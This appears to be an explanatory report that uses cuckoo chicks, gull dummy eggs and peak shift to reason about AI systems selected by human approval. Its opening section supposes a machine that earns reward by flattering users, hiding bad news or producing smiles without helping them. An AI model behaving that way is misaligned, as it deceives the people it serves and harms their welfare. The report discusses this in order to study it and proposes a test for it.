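# What supernormal stimuli and brood parasites suggest about machine care that responds to cues

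## What cue-based care is and why birds are compared with machines

The common cuckoo leaves its young for other birds to raise. Biologists call an animal that does this a brood parasite, and the animal that raises the young its host. The female cuckoo lays a single egg in the nest of a smaller species, such as the reed warbler, and the cuckoo chick hatches before the warblers' own. When it is a few hours old, still naked and blind, it pushes the other eggs out. Davies (1999), in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, reported that the warblers feed the chick for about 20 days in the nest and another two weeks after it leaves, and that cuckoo hosts keep bringing food even when the chick has grown to six times their own weight.

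The warblers work hard for nearly five weeks raising a cuckoo chick because they respond to its open mouth and begging call.

A similar problem may arise with artificial intelligence (AI). People now use AI systems as tutors, advisers and companions, and developers want these systems to be good for their users. But when developers choose between two versions of a system, they mostly see what users show or say, such as a smile, a thumbs-up or a statement that the answer helped. If people select a system for caring behaviour, it might serve users' welfare, or it might respond to the smile and the thumbs-up as the warbler responds to the open mouth.

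### Terms

In this report, care means a disposition to spend one's own resources on another's good. A bird spends food and time and risks its safety. A machine might spend computation, or give up a high rating that a less honest answer would have earned. The definition does not require the caregiver to feel anything, so we can apply it to a warbler and a computer program without settling what either experiences.

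Welfare is how well life goes for a person or animal, regardless of what they show or say. A patient may thank a doctor for a treatment that is harming him. Welfare also differs from fitness, which is roughly an organism's success in leaving descendants, and natural selection works on fitness. Cofnas (2016), in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, distinguished the two using the example of mice in a place without cats. Their mechanisms for escaping cats no longer do what they evolved to do, and the mice are better off. For a hungry nestling, welfare and fitness mostly coincide, since food both keeps it alive and makes it comfortable.

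A cue is an observable feature that a caregiver responds to, such as the size of an egg, a call, a smile or a rating. A signal is a cue that evolved, or that someone produces, because of its effect on the one who perceives it. Biologists often treat cues and signals as separate classes. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* (Smit, 2016) adopted a definition in which a signal requires both that the sender's act evolved because of its effect and that the receiver's response evolved to be affected by it. If only the response evolved, the feature is a cue. A predator's height, for example, is a cue because it did not evolve to alarm other animals.

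Cues can turn into signals, as in Smit's example of dogs baring their teeth. Bared teeth were at first a cue that a bite was coming, and an animal that noticed them could flee in time. Selection on both parties then turned the display into a threat that dogs use in contests. The difference matters for care because the sender of a signal stands to gain from the response. A chick that begs more effectively may get more food, whereas an egg does not grow larger to get more care.

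A proxy is a measurable quantity that people or processes use in place of the thing that matters. A cue becomes a proxy when it guides care. For example, a hospital that asks patients how satisfied they are has collected a cue, and satisfaction becomes a proxy for their welfare if the hospital then uses the answers to set nurses' pay.

### Why selection produces responses to cues

Animals respond to cues because they must act before they can know the results. Robertson and Hutto (2006), in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, observed that the cues an animal uses to make a choice are usually at least one step removed from the reason natural selection favoured that choice. A bird settling in a wood in spring cannot count the insects that will be there when its chicks hatch, but it can see fresh green leaves. Similarly, a parent cannot wait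 to learn whether a chick will survive to breed the next year before feeding it, because the chick would starve.

According to Cofnas, such tracking requires that the condition in the world make some internal state of the animal more likely, and that another mechanism in the animal use that state as a sign of the condition. A chameleon on a brown branch turns brown because an internal state that normally occurs with brown surfaces causes its pigments to move. Likewise, a hungry chick's open mouth and call must bring about some state in the parent that leads it to give the chick insects. Anything else that brings about the same state can also get the insects.

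This arrangement can spread with an imperfect cue, as long as the cue has been reliable often enough and following it has taken little enough time and risk. Davies put the rate of cuckoo parasitism on reed warblers across Britain at 6%. At that rate, a warbler that feeds whatever chick it finds in its nest will have no cuckoo in about 94 nests out of 100. It also spends no time inspecting its young and doesn't risk throwing out one of its own.

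Responding to a cue causes trouble when the cue appears without the condition it used to signal. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, a 2026 paper on human psychology, describes many evolved responses as "if–then" rules, such as eating food at once if it tastes sweet. That rule served people well while food was scarce and sweetness meant ripe fruit. *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) calls it an "evolutionary trap" when a cue is no longer followed by the outcome it once was. Robertson and Hutto give the example of newly hatched sea turtles, which find the sea at night by the light of the open horizon and are drawn inland by the lamps of beachfront buildings. According to *Evolution of the polycrisis*, a 2024 paper, seabirds cannot tell the cues of floating plastic from those of plankton.

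Robertson and Hutto distinguished three routes into such a trap, using a bird's choice of habitat:

- The cue grows stronger while quality stays the same, as when a restoration programme plants shrubs in poor habitat and the bird judges habitat by its shrubs.
- Quality falls while the cue stays the same, as when foresters spray a wood against insects and the leaves remain green.
- Both happen together, as they would if the spray also made the leaves glisten.

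They also separated traps by severity. In an "equal-preference" trap the animal cannot tell the worse option from the better, and in a "severe" trap it prefers the worse one. Similarly, a caregiver that cannot distinguish real help from apparent help will sometimes do good by accident, but one that prefers apparent help will pass over real help when both are available.

### Three ways for care to miss its object

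Care that responds to cues can fail in at least three ways, and the bird evidence covers only two of them.

One way to misdirect cue-based care is to exaggerate the cue. Davies cited experiments by Baerends and Drent (1982) in which herring gulls were more attracted to a model egg, slightly larger and more finely speckled than their own, than to a real one. A supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated version of a natural cue that draws a stronger response than the natural one. Nobody benefits when a gull sits on the model egg, because the experimenter made it to learn what the gull responds to and the egg has no welfare.

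Another is imposture, in which someone other than the proper recipient produces the cue, as a cuckoo chick does. Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998), in *Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls*, studied how a single cuckoo chick gets as much food from reed warblers as a whole brood would, and attributed this largely to the chick's rapid call. An impostor also has less reason to hold back. A nestling that begs for more than its share takes food from siblings that carry many of the same genes. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (2025) points out that a parasitic chick has no relatives in the nest and so loses little this way. Imposture and exaggeration often occur together. Davies found it intriguing that cuckoo eggs tend to differ from host eggs in the same two respects, size and fineness of speckling, that made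 the dummy egg attractive to gulls.

The cuckoo chick really is hungry, and the food the warblers bring does it good. Their care fails because the chick is not theirs. The nearest machine equivalent would be a swindler who feigns distress to get an AI system's help. That is a real possibility, but it is different from the worry that the system serves the right person badly.

That worry belongs to the remaining failure, in which the caregiver itself causes the cue. Suppose a machine's training rewards it whenever the person it looks after smiles. (Smiles are the usual example because an early proposal for safe machines relied on them.) The machine can earn the reward by solving the person's problem, but also by flattering them, hiding bad news, or moving their facial muscles more directly. Unlike in the cases of the dummy and the impostor, the right person gives the right cue, sometimes sincerely,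 but the caregiver has caused it without improving that person's life.

This self-made cue has no clear counterpart in the bird cases, partly because begging and smiling occur at different points in an act of care. Begging comes before feeding and signals a need, and feeding stops it. A smile or a rating comes after care and signals satisfaction, and the caregiver succeeds by getting more of it. A reed warbler would show the same failure if it found a way to silence hungry chicks without feeding them, but neither the dummy eggs nor the cuckoos involve this. Evidence on self-made cues therefore has to come from machines.

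### How people select machines

Selection here means any process that copies some variants more than others according to their results. Three such processes act on AI systems, and each resembles natural selection only in some respects.

An evolutionary algorithm is the closest copy of natural selection. A programmer starts with a population of candidates, say 100 sets of numbers that each control a simulated robot. A scoring rule, called the fitness function, rates how well each robot performs. The program keeps the best 20 candidates, discards the rest, and makes five copies of each survivor with small random changes. It repeats this cycle, perhaps for thousands of generations. The process has variation, inheritance and unequal copying, as evolution in nature does. But nobody decides what counts as success for a warbler, whose lineage either continues or does not, whereas a person writes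 the algorithm's scoring rule. If that rule counts smiles, the program will select candidates that produce more of them, however they do it.

Most of today's conversational systems are made by a different process, training on human feedback. It begins with a language model, a large network that has learned to predict text. The developers have the model write two responses to the same request and ask people which they prefer. These choices express approval, which is a cue. Since nobody can judge the millions of responses that training needs, the developers use the recorded choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any response a score that predicts what people would prefer. In the usual formula, if two responses have scores *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that people will prefer the one with score *a* is 1/(1 + e^−(*a*−*b*)). Equal scores give each response a 50% chance,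 while a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance and a two-point lead about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm changes the language model's internal numbers to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour, because the reward model's scores become unreliable for text unlike anything people have judged. This process resembles natural selection in that behaviour varies and results determine which behaviour becomes common. But no population reproduces. The algorithm makes calculated changes to a single network, whereas mutation makes undirected changes to many organisms, and "copying" applies to ways of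 responding more than to whole models.

Markets also select among finished models. Users try several, keep the one they like and stop paying for the others. The developer of a popular model can use the income to build a successor, which tends to keep the features that sold. As in natural selection, models vary and some are copied more than others. Inheritance is looser than in animals, because a company can quickly imitate a rival's feature, which a warbler cannot do with another species' egg markings. Buyers also respond to price and speed, and they can read independent tests before they choose. Sometimes the buyer is not the person whose welfare is at stake, as when a school buys an AI tutor for its pupils.

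All three processes differ from the birds' evolution in what they reward. Natural selection favours warblers that leave surviving offspring, and their response to begging calls evolved as a means to that end. A warbler that raises only cuckoos leaves no descendants, so selection can in time work against the error. Where people train or choose machines by approval, the cue is part of the score itself. A response that wins approval but harms the person counts as a success, and nothing in the process corrects it unless somebody measures welfare separately. Unlike evolution, though, developers can foresee the problem and change the score.

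### What the comparison can establish

The comparison with birds can suggest a mechanism. Selection leaves an animal disposed to respond to a cue that accompanied success, and the animal keeps responding even when the cue and success separate. A machine selected by approval will not necessarily end up responding to approval, however. Helping people is a dependable way to please them, so training might well produce a system that responds to their welfare. The two kinds of system will behave alike as long as welfare and approval go together, just as, before a cuckoo hatches, a warbler that recognises its own chicks would look the same as one that feeds any open mouth.

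The analogy can therefore also suggest a test, which is to look for cases where what people approve of differs from what is good for them. Robertson and Hutto's requirements for demonstrating a trap apply fairly directly to machines. They required evidence that animals prefer one option, or at least do not avoid it, and a reasonable measure of fitness in each option, showing that fitness is lower in the one the animals chose. For a machine, researchers would need to show that the system favours responses that win approval, measure how people fare by some means other than their approval, and find that people fare worse with the responses the system favours.

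The comparison with birds cannot prove that machines will fail in this way, or how often. Gulls and language models have no common ancestry, are built differently, and were shaped by processes that differ in the ways already described. Even in animals, it has been hard to establish how often a known mechanism causes failures. Biologists had accepted the idea of ecological traps in principle for decades, but when Robertson and Hutto applied their requirements to the published studies, they found only a few solid examples. They concluded that such traps are rare, difficult to detect, or both.

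## Exaggerated eggs, beaks and baby faces in experiments since the 1930s

From the 1930s onward, ethologists, who study animal behavior in natural conditions, used dummies to find out which cues animals respond to. The Austrian Konrad Lorenz supplied much of the theory and the Dutchman Niko Tinbergen many of the experiments. Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, described Lorenz's observation that a domestic hen will run to rescue a chick in distress only if she hears its call. If the chick calls from behind a screen, she runs to it at once. If it struggles under a glass dome, where she can see it but not hear it, she does nothing, although it needs help just as much.

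### How a dummy experiment works

The experimenter picks a response that is easy to count, such as pecks, attacks or eggs rolled back into the nest. The experimenter then builds two models that differ in only one feature and shows the animals each model for the same length of time. If they respond more to one, the feature matters. That model is then compared with a live animal. If the live animal draws a stronger response, the model lacks some other cue.

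Tinbergen and his colleagues tested which cues make a male three-spined stickleback, a small fish, attack. In spring the male turns red on the throat and belly and attacks other males that enter his territory. The researchers made one set of models with red undersides and another in the silver of a non-breeding fish. Each set included dead sticklebacks and much cruder shapes. They put the models into more than 20 occupied territories, in irregular order and with pauses between. The males attacked the red-bellied models much more intensely, and the models' exact shape made little difference. Models with a red back provoked much weaker attacks than models with a red belly, so the position of the red mattered. A male raised without ever seeing another stickleback responded to the models in the same way, which suggests that the response did not have to be learned from other fish.

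The counts need careful interpretation because several cues usually act together. In Tinbergen's account, an animal's internal readiness and the effects of the separate cues add up, and the animal responds when the total passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 9, a male's red belly adds 3 and his zigzag courtship dance adds 4. A female with a readiness of 6 responds with or without the red, because her total is 13 with both cues and 10 with the dance alone. A female with a readiness of 4 responds only with the red, because her total is 11 with both cues and 8 with the dance alone. An earlier researcher, Leiner, had found that females would mate under red light, where the belly does not stand out, and concluded that the colour had no function. Tinbergen pointed out that this finding showed only that the other cues could be enough.

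If cues add up, one strong enough cue can make up for the absence of the others. David Lack found something close to this in experiments with English robins. Robins holding a territory attacked a tuft of red breast feathers but ignored a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast.

The order of the tests matters too. A stickleback that has just fought a convincing dummy stays easier to provoke for some minutes, so a poor dummy shown next will seem more effective than it is. Tinbergen found that showing both models at once and letting the animal choose can hide a real difference. He and his colleagues offered female grayling butterflies a mixture of normal males and males without their scent organs, and the females accepted both kinds equally often. Apparently the scent of a normal male aroused the female, who then accepted whichever male reached her. When they presented the two kinds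 in turn, the females accepted normal males markedly more often, though the number of tests was small.

### Eggs

Sitting on eggs is demanding care, and gulls will do it for a wide range of objects. In experiments that Tinbergen and Booy published in 1937, herring gulls responded equally to blue, yellow, black and white eggs, but the shape mattered. Red was an exception, because gulls throw red objects out of the nest. Different cues governed different steps in caring for the same egg. A gull that found a red wooden egg of normal size and shape began to sit down, pecked at the egg, and began to sit down again. If it managed to settle, it came to rest, because it could now feel the egg and the colour no longer had any effect.

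Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen's, took the egg work much further at the University of Groningen. According to *L’univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*, a review of his research with Rudolf Drent, the Groningen group studied herring gulls for twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974. The University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs* describes about 200 dummy eggs painted with different patterns, as well as glass, square and giant ones. Baerends and his students took them to a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling, replaced real eggs with them and watched what the birds did.

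A gull that finds an egg beside its nest will normally roll it back in with its bill. In experiments, gulls did not retrieve flat eggs and showed little interest in square ones, but they would do almost anything to recover a very large egg with rounded corners. According to the university's account, they cared little about colour or spots. Davies, summarising the same research, also reports a preference for larger eggs but gives the markings more weight, writing that gulls preferred a slightly larger and more finely speckled egg to their own.

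The Groningen group often set two dummy eggs side by side and recorded which one the gull took first. Gulls tend to favour one side of the nest, so if a gull passed over the egg on that side to take a larger one, the difference in size had outweighed the difference in position. The researchers used this side preference as a rough scale for comparing features as different as size and colour.

Before biologists began these experiments, a preference for the larger egg would rarely have harmed a gull. Roughly egg-shaped objects beside its nest were nearly always its own eggs, so choosing the largest would still have meant choosing one of its own.

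### Beaks

The best-known dummy experiment tested how herring gull chicks respond to an adult's bill. The bill is yellow with a red patch near the tip of the lower half, and chicks peck at the patch to be fed. In 1937 Friedrich Goethe showed newly hatched chicks two stuffed gull heads, one in natural colours and the other with its red patch painted yellow. Two chicks he had taken from the nest soon after hatching pecked 66 times at the head with the red patch and 26 times at the other. Tinbergen thought the test should also include patches of other colours and in other positions, and he ran such an experiment with cardboard heads.

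In Tinbergen's original results, chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one, though many accounts cite his experiment as showing that they prefer red. *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) explains how the popular version arose. Tinbergen had shown the red-patched head more often than any other, and he later attributed the unexpected result to this mistake and adjusted his figures. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of Carel ten Cate's, recounted that Tinbergen left his data sheets and models behind when he moved from Leiden to Oxford, and that ten Cate noticed the discrepancies when he examined them. In a separate 2009 essay, ten Cate traced how Tinbergen's successive descriptions of when and how he did the experiment, and of what he found, moved further from the original data.

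At the suggestion of some of his students, ten Cate and colleagues repeated the work with replicas of the original models. They first copied Tinbergen's actual procedure, showing the red patch more often than the rest. Red again failed to come first, and the chicks' interest in the red-patched head fell disproportionately. The researchers then showed every model equally often, which Tinbergen had claimed to do but never did. The red patch now came first and the order of the other models did not change, so Tinbergen's corrected figures were about right.

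Tinbergen and Perdeck (1950) offered herring gull chicks a long, thin red rod with three white bands near its tip. The chicks pecked at the rod more than at a realistic model of a parent's head, and it is now a standard example of a supernormal stimulus. The red patch on a normal bill is a natural cue, so the chicks' response to it does not itself show that exaggeration works.

Other gulls did not all respond to exaggeration in the same way. Hailman (1962), in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head*, tested a related species on an island off North Carolina. He and his wife held each cardboard head in front of a chick for one minute, moved it slightly and counted the pecks. Each chick saw five models in random order. One series, shown to nine chicks, varied the bill:

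| Bill on the model | Mean pecks per minute |
|---|---|
| More pointed tip | 26.9 |
| Standard | 26.8 |
| Very long and thin | 20.7 |
| Rounded tip | 10.1 |
| Very short | 10.0 |

The long, thin bill, which outperforms a normal one in herring gulls, did no better than the standard model in Hailman's experiment. Hailman tested too few chicks to separate it statistically from the models ranked above or below it, and he warned that studies of different species had used different techniques and chicks of different ages. Even so, his results count against any rule that animals always prefer a more exaggerated cue.

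Hailman also repeated Tinbergen and Perdeck's suggestion that the long dummy bill may be less exaggerated than it looks to an experimenter. A gull's bill is flattened from side to side, so a chick looking up at it from between its parent's legs sees something long and narrow. The dummy may resemble this view, which the chick often has.

In another series, Hailman added white "food" to the bill of a detailed laughing gull head. Pecking fell from 23.3 a minute to 1.9, and the chicks often turned away and tried to hide. The food probably looked strange to them. He concluded that the parent's bill, not the food, is the main visual cue for pecking in this species.

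Hailman also varied the colours of the head and bill, but with only seven chicks he found no significant differences. He still regarded bill colour as an important part of the cue in other gulls, citing among other work *The response of chicks of the Franklin Gull to parental bill color* (Collias and Collias, 1957), a study of whether the adult's bright red bill helps to stimulate the chicks' feeding responses. *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot* reports an experiment in which researchers varied the size of the spot on a dummy head only as much as it varies among real gulls, and the chicks' begging changed strongly. Any bias towards larger spots may therefore extend a response to size that already exists within the natural range.

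### Baby faces

Lorenz argued in 1943, in *Die angeborenen Formen möglicher Erfahrung* ("The innate forms of possible experience"), that people respond to infants in a similar way. He listed the features that he believed prompt care, which he called the *Kindchenschema*, or infant schema: a large head for the body, a high bulging forehead, large eyes set low in the face, round cheeks, short thick limbs and clumsy movements. He illustrated it by pairing a child, a lap dog and other round-faced creatures with longer-faced adults or relatives. The drawings are persuasive, but they are not an experiment and cannot show that these features cause the response. A child and an adult differ in many features at once, and anyone comparing them knows which is the child.

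Glocker and colleagues (2009), in *Baby schema in infant faces induces cuteness perception and motivation for caretaking in adults*, applied the dummy method to photographs. They measured the proportions of infants' faces and digitally made two altered versions of each, a high-schema version with a rounder face and higher forehead and a low-schema version with a narrower face and lower forehead. The rest of each portrait stayed the same, so differences between individual babies could not explain the result. They asked 122 undergraduates to rate how cute the infants were and how much they wanted to take care of them. The students rated the high-schema faces higher on both questions than the unaltered or low-schema faces.

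The study shows that people respond to these proportions, much as gull chicks respond to the size of the spot. Because the altered faces still looked like photographs of real babies, it does not show how people would respond to proportions more exaggerated than any real baby's.

The study also doesn't show that anyone would care more for a rounder-faced baby. The students never met the infants, and they could wish to look after every baby in the set without giving up sleep, food or money, whereas a gull sitting on a dummy egg at least gives up time. A parent with a crying child also has other cues, habits, duties and a history with that child, any of which might matter more than the height of its forehead. The pictures didn't show which infant needed help, either. To learn whether cuteness misdirects care, researchers would have to vary appearance and need separately and record what people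 did.

### Why exaggeration works

To explain why an animal might prefer something none of its ancestors met, Staddon (1975) argued in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli* that selection can shape a response only over the range of cues that occurred. Outside that range, no animal gained or lost anything by how it responded.

Suppose a species lays eggs of sizes 1 to 10, and larger eggs are more likely to hatch. Two birds inherit different rules for how strongly to respond to an egg. Under rule A, the strength of the response equals the egg's size, however large the egg is. Under rule B, it also equals the size up to 10, but then falls by one for each unit above 10.

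| Egg size | Response under rule A | Response under rule B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 5 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 |

As long as no egg is larger than 10, the two birds make the same choices and, other things being equal, raise the same number of chicks, so selection favors neither rule, even over a million generations. If an experimenter then puts a dummy of size 20 next to an egg of size 10, the bird with rule A leaves its own egg for the dummy, which the bird with rule B ignores.

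This explains how a supernormal response can survive, but not why rule A should be more common than rule B. Rule A may be easier to build, since a nervous system needs some extra mechanism to make a response rise and then fall. Selection within the natural range may also push in only one direction. A gull loses something by responding to objects smaller than an egg, such as pebbles or bits of shell, but nothing in its evolutionary past penalised it for responding to objects that were too large.

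Psychologists have found a similar effect, called peak shift, in responses that animals learn. Hanson (1959), in *Effects of discrimination training on stimulus generalization*, rewarded pigeons for pecking at a yellowish-green light of 550 nanometres. He also trained some of them not to peck at a slightly yellower light, such as one of 560. He then showed them all a range of colours without rewarding them. Pigeons trained only with the rewarded light pecked most at 550, while those also trained not to peck at the yellower light pecked most at about 540, even though they had never been rewarded for pecking at that colour.

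The traditional explanation is that the bird learns an attraction to one light and an aversion to the other, both spread to neighbouring colours, and the bird acts on the difference. Suppose the attraction is 10 at 550 nanometres and falls by 1 for every 10 nanometres on either side, while the aversion is 6 at 560 and falls by 2 for every 10 nanometres until it reaches zero. The difference is 3 at 560, 6 at 550, 7 at 540, 8 at 530 and 7 at 520. The bird should therefore respond most at 530, which is shifted from the rewarded light away from the one it avoids. The subtraction gets the direction of the shift right, but it wrongly predicts that the response at the new peak will be weaker than the response at 550 of a bird with no aversion. Hanson's pigeons pecked more at their new peak than birds trained only on 550 did at 550.

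Peak shift develops over hours of training and evolved responses develop over generations, but both have the same structure. Animals come to hold back from cues on one side of the useful one because responding to them is penalised, and they have no experience of cues on the other side. An exaggerated cue is therefore most likely to work if it is exaggerated away from the penalised side. The argument may also apply to impostors such as the cuckoo chick, whose red gape some biologists have suggested is an exaggerated cue of this sort.

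### Selected networks that preferred what they had never met

Staddon's argument is not specific to bird brains. If it is right, a machine shaped by selection over a limited range of patterns should also respond unpredictably to patterns outside that range, and may respond more strongly to an exaggerated pattern than to the one it was selected for. Enquist and Arak tested a similar idea with a computer simulation in *Selection of exaggerated male traits by female aesthetic senses* (1993).

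The researchers wanted to explain why females of many species prefer males with extravagant ornaments, such as very long tails. They simulated each female as a small artificial neural network with a grid of input cells that served as a retina, a middle layer of cells, and one output cell whose activity represented the strength of her response. Simple patterns on the grid represented birds. An evolutionary algorithm varied the strengths of the connections between cells and selected networks by how accurately they responded to long-tailed males of their own species and not to short-tailed birds.

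Enquist and Arak then showed the networks patterns that had played no part in the selection. Some had more exaggerated features than the male patterns and drew a stronger response. When the researchers also let the male patterns evolve, by copying those that drew the strongest responses, the patterns became more exaggerated over the generations, even though the scoring rule included no preference for exaggeration.

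A much simpler network shows how this can happen. Each lit cell in a bird's tail adds 1 to a total, and the network's response is that total minus 3. A short tail of two cells gives −1, a rejection, and a long tail of four cells gives 1, an acceptance, so the network sorts every bird in its training correctly. A tail of six cells, which never appeared in training, gives 3, three times the response to a male of the network's own species. Rejecting the longer tail would require some further mechanism, and selection didn't favor one because no such tail ever appeared.

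The main criticism was that such networks are too simple to reveal much about animals. Dawkins and Guilford (1995), in *An exaggerated preference for simple neural network models of signal evolution?*, argued that real perception does far more than these networks can, and that the biases may be products of the models' limitations. An animal can, for instance, recognise the same object from different distances and angles, and learn from what happens after it responds. Bullock and Cliff (1997) re-examined a later model in which Enquist and Arak had reported that preferences for symmetrical signals evolved, and found that the outcome depended on particular design choices. If small changes in design alter which preferences appear, the simulations are weak evidence that any particular preference in nature arose in this way.

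These objections are weaker when applied to machines. A network is a poor stand-in for a peahen, but it is a real example of a selected network, and this one acquired a preference that was not in its scoring rule. The example is still a small one, because the networks had no disposition to care for anything and sorted only a few simple patterns, whereas a modern language model is trained on an enormous variety of text. Wider training would remove many such errors, because selection can act on any case that comes up. In the egg example, a species that began to meet eggs of size 15 would soon lose rule A if responding to them meant raising fewer chicks. But rules that gave the same responses up to size 15 could still differ at size 20. Over-optimised reward models have a similar problem.

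## How a cuckoo chick gets fed, in experiments from 1989 to 2025

A cuckoo chick's begging works on parents that already respond to the begging of their own young. Even in an ordinary nest, parents and chicks have different interests in who gets the food.

### Begging between parents and their own young

In 1974 the biologist Robert Trivers described parent–offspring conflict. A parent is equally related to all its chicks, so natural selection favours parents that give each insect to the chick that benefits most. A chick shares only about half its genes with a full sibling, so selection favours chicks that value a sibling's gain half as much as their own. Suppose an insect is worth 4 units to the calling chick and 6 to its sibling. The parent does better to feed the sibling, but the calling chick does better to get the insect itself, because half of 6 is only 3. If the sibling's gain were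 10, half of which is 5, both parent and chick would do better if the sibling ate.

This conflict makes it hard to see how parents could learn anything from begging. If begging did not reduce a chick's fitness, selection would favour chicks that exaggerated their hunger, and parents would do better to ignore the begging. Godfray (1991), in *Signalling of need by offspring to their parents*, argued that begging can truly reflect need provided that it reduces the chick's fitness and that extra food benefits a needier chick more.

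For example, suppose loud begging does a chick 3 units of harm, through the energy it burns and the predators it may attract. The extra food it brings has a benefit of 5 units for a hungry chick and 2 for a well-fed one. Loud begging would leave the hungry chick 2 units better off and the well-fed chick 1 unit worse off, so only the hungry chick does it and the parents can rely on the noise. If loud begging did only 1 unit of harm, both chicks would do it and the parents couldn't tell from the noise which one was hungry.

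Biologists disagree about how well this describes real nests. Godfray and Johnstone (2000), in *Begging and bleating*, reviewed a challenge to the theory based on the cost of signalling. Dearborn and Lichtenstein (2002), in *Begging Behaviour and Host Exploitation in Parasitic Cowbirds*, judged that begging seems to take very little energy. Royle, Parker and Hartley (2002), in *Begging for control*, pointed out that the evidence for honest begging also fits models in which chicks rather than parents control who gets the food.

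Kinship may also keep begging honest, even when begging does a chick no harm, because a chick that deceives its parents takes food from its own relatives. According to *The limits to cost free signalling of need between relatives*, this honesty is likely to be stable only if need varies so much that the least needy chicks would gain far less from extra food than the neediest.

### What a parasite saves

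A parasitic chick usually has no relatives in the nest, so in the insect example it does better to take the food, no matter how much the host's chick would have gained from it. Begging still has direct drawbacks for the parasitic chick.

Attracting predators may be the more serious of these drawbacks. Dearborn tested whether begging calls do this, using cowbirds, American brood parasites that usually grow up alongside the host's own chicks. He set out artificial nests and played loud, frequent cowbird calls at some, the quieter, less frequent calls of indigo buntings at others, and nothing at the rest. Predators tended to raid the nests with cowbird calls most often and the silent ones least. Dearborn and Lichtenstein acknowledge several flaws in the method, and studies of real nests have not consistently found more predation at those with a cowbird.

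Comparisons between species support the idea that kinship restrains begging. Briskie and colleagues found in 1994 that nestlings call more loudly in species whose nestmates are less closely related. They controlled for shared ancestry and included both cowbirds and non-parasitic species in which a brood often has more than one father. Redondo compared great spotted cuckoos with the magpie chicks they grow up beside and found that the cuckoos begged more when equally deprived of food.

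In a closer comparison, however, Rivers et al. (2013) reared brown-headed cowbirds and red-winged blackbirds, a closely related species that raises its own young, in the same kinds of host nest. The blackbirds begged at least as intensely as the cowbirds. Rivers et al. suggested that blackbird chicks may compete unusually hard in their own nests, or that the ones in the experiment were in poor condition. Whatever the reason, a parasitic chick's loud begging is not necessarily a result of parasitism.

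Exaggerated begging can still carry information about hunger. Lichtenstein hand-fed parasitic and host chicks, or kept food from them, and recorded how they begged. Both cowbird species she tested begged less after a meal and more after going without, so they were not simply begging as hard as possible all the time. Shiny cowbirds begged harder than the chicks of their thrush hosts in every condition, but brown-headed cowbirds begged about as hard as the yellow warbler chicks they were compared with. Dearborn and Lichtenstein describe the shiny cowbird's begging as dishonest but still informative. They also note that its nests were safer from predators and that it was much smaller than its nestmates, so lack of kinship may not explain the whole difference.

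### A chick that sounds like a brood

Cowbird chicks compete with the host's chicks for food. A common cuckoo chick pushes the host's chicks out of the nest, so it has no competition, but it must get its hosts to bring enough food for a very large chick. Brooke and Davies found in 1989 that hosts bring a lone cuckoo about as much food as they bring an average brood of their own. Hosts of the common cuckoo will accept any foreign chick, but that doesn't explain why they bring the cuckoo so much food.

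To test whether a cuckoo chick gets so much food because of its size, Davies and colleagues replaced a reed warbler brood with a single blackbird or song thrush chick that weighed about as much as a cuckoo chick. The warblers fed it much less than they would have fed a cuckoo, at about the rate they feed one chick of their own.

The cuckoo's call was the more promising explanation. To a human listener, its rapid "si-si-si-si" sounds like a nestful of warblers. The separate notes are similar to those of a single warbler chick, but the cuckoo repeats them much faster:

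| Chicks in the nest | Approximate calls per second |
|---|---|
| One reed warbler | 0.3 |
| One blackbird or song thrush | 1 |
| A reed warbler brood | 3.6 |
| One cuckoo | 5.6 |

To test whether the calls caused the extra feeding, Davies and colleagues put a loudspeaker by reed warbler nests holding a single blackbird or thrush chick. When they played cuckoo calls, the warblers fed the chick as much as they would a cuckoo chick. Recordings of a reed warbler brood had the same effect.

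To test whether any extra noise would make the parents work harder, the researchers played calls at nests with natural warbler broods. Cuckoo calls and brood calls each raised the feeding rate, but the calls of a single warbler chick did not. The warblers were therefore responding to something that a cuckoo and a brood share and a single warbler chick lacks, and the rate of calling is the most obvious candidate.

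A cuckoo chick's calls can resemble a brood's without copying the host's notes. Butchart, Kilner and colleagues (2003) compared the calls of four host species with those of the cuckoos that specialise in each. The structure of the notes differed between the hosts but not between their cuckoos.

Some parasites adjust their calls to the birds that raise them. Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, an Australian species, usually grows up with superb fairy-wrens, and when newly hatched it calls much as their chicks do. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* describes how, when researchers move a young cuckoo to the nest of a buff-rumped thornbill, its calls change in length and frequency range over the nestling period until they closely resemble those of thornbill chicks. Davies had asked whether a cuckoo might develop its call in this way by keeping whichever version brought the most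 food, which would mean that the hosts were training the chick to exploit them.

### One mouth against four

Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999) studied what a warbler sees when it arrives with food, a question the playbacks had left open. In Sridhar's 2017 interview, *Revisiting Kilner et al. 1999*, Rebecca Kilner said the team wanted to know whether cuckoo chicks had a special trick for extracting care or used the rules by which nestlings and parents already communicate. She concluded that the chicks "just tap into the existing rules."

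Reed warblers use both the open mouths they see and the calls they hear to decide how much food to bring. They can judge what the brood needs more accurately from the two signals together than from either alone. A cuckoo chick has only one mouth to show, which is a weak visual stimulus compared with a brood, although biologists had often described the sight of it as irresistible. The chick makes up for the weak visual stimulus by calling.

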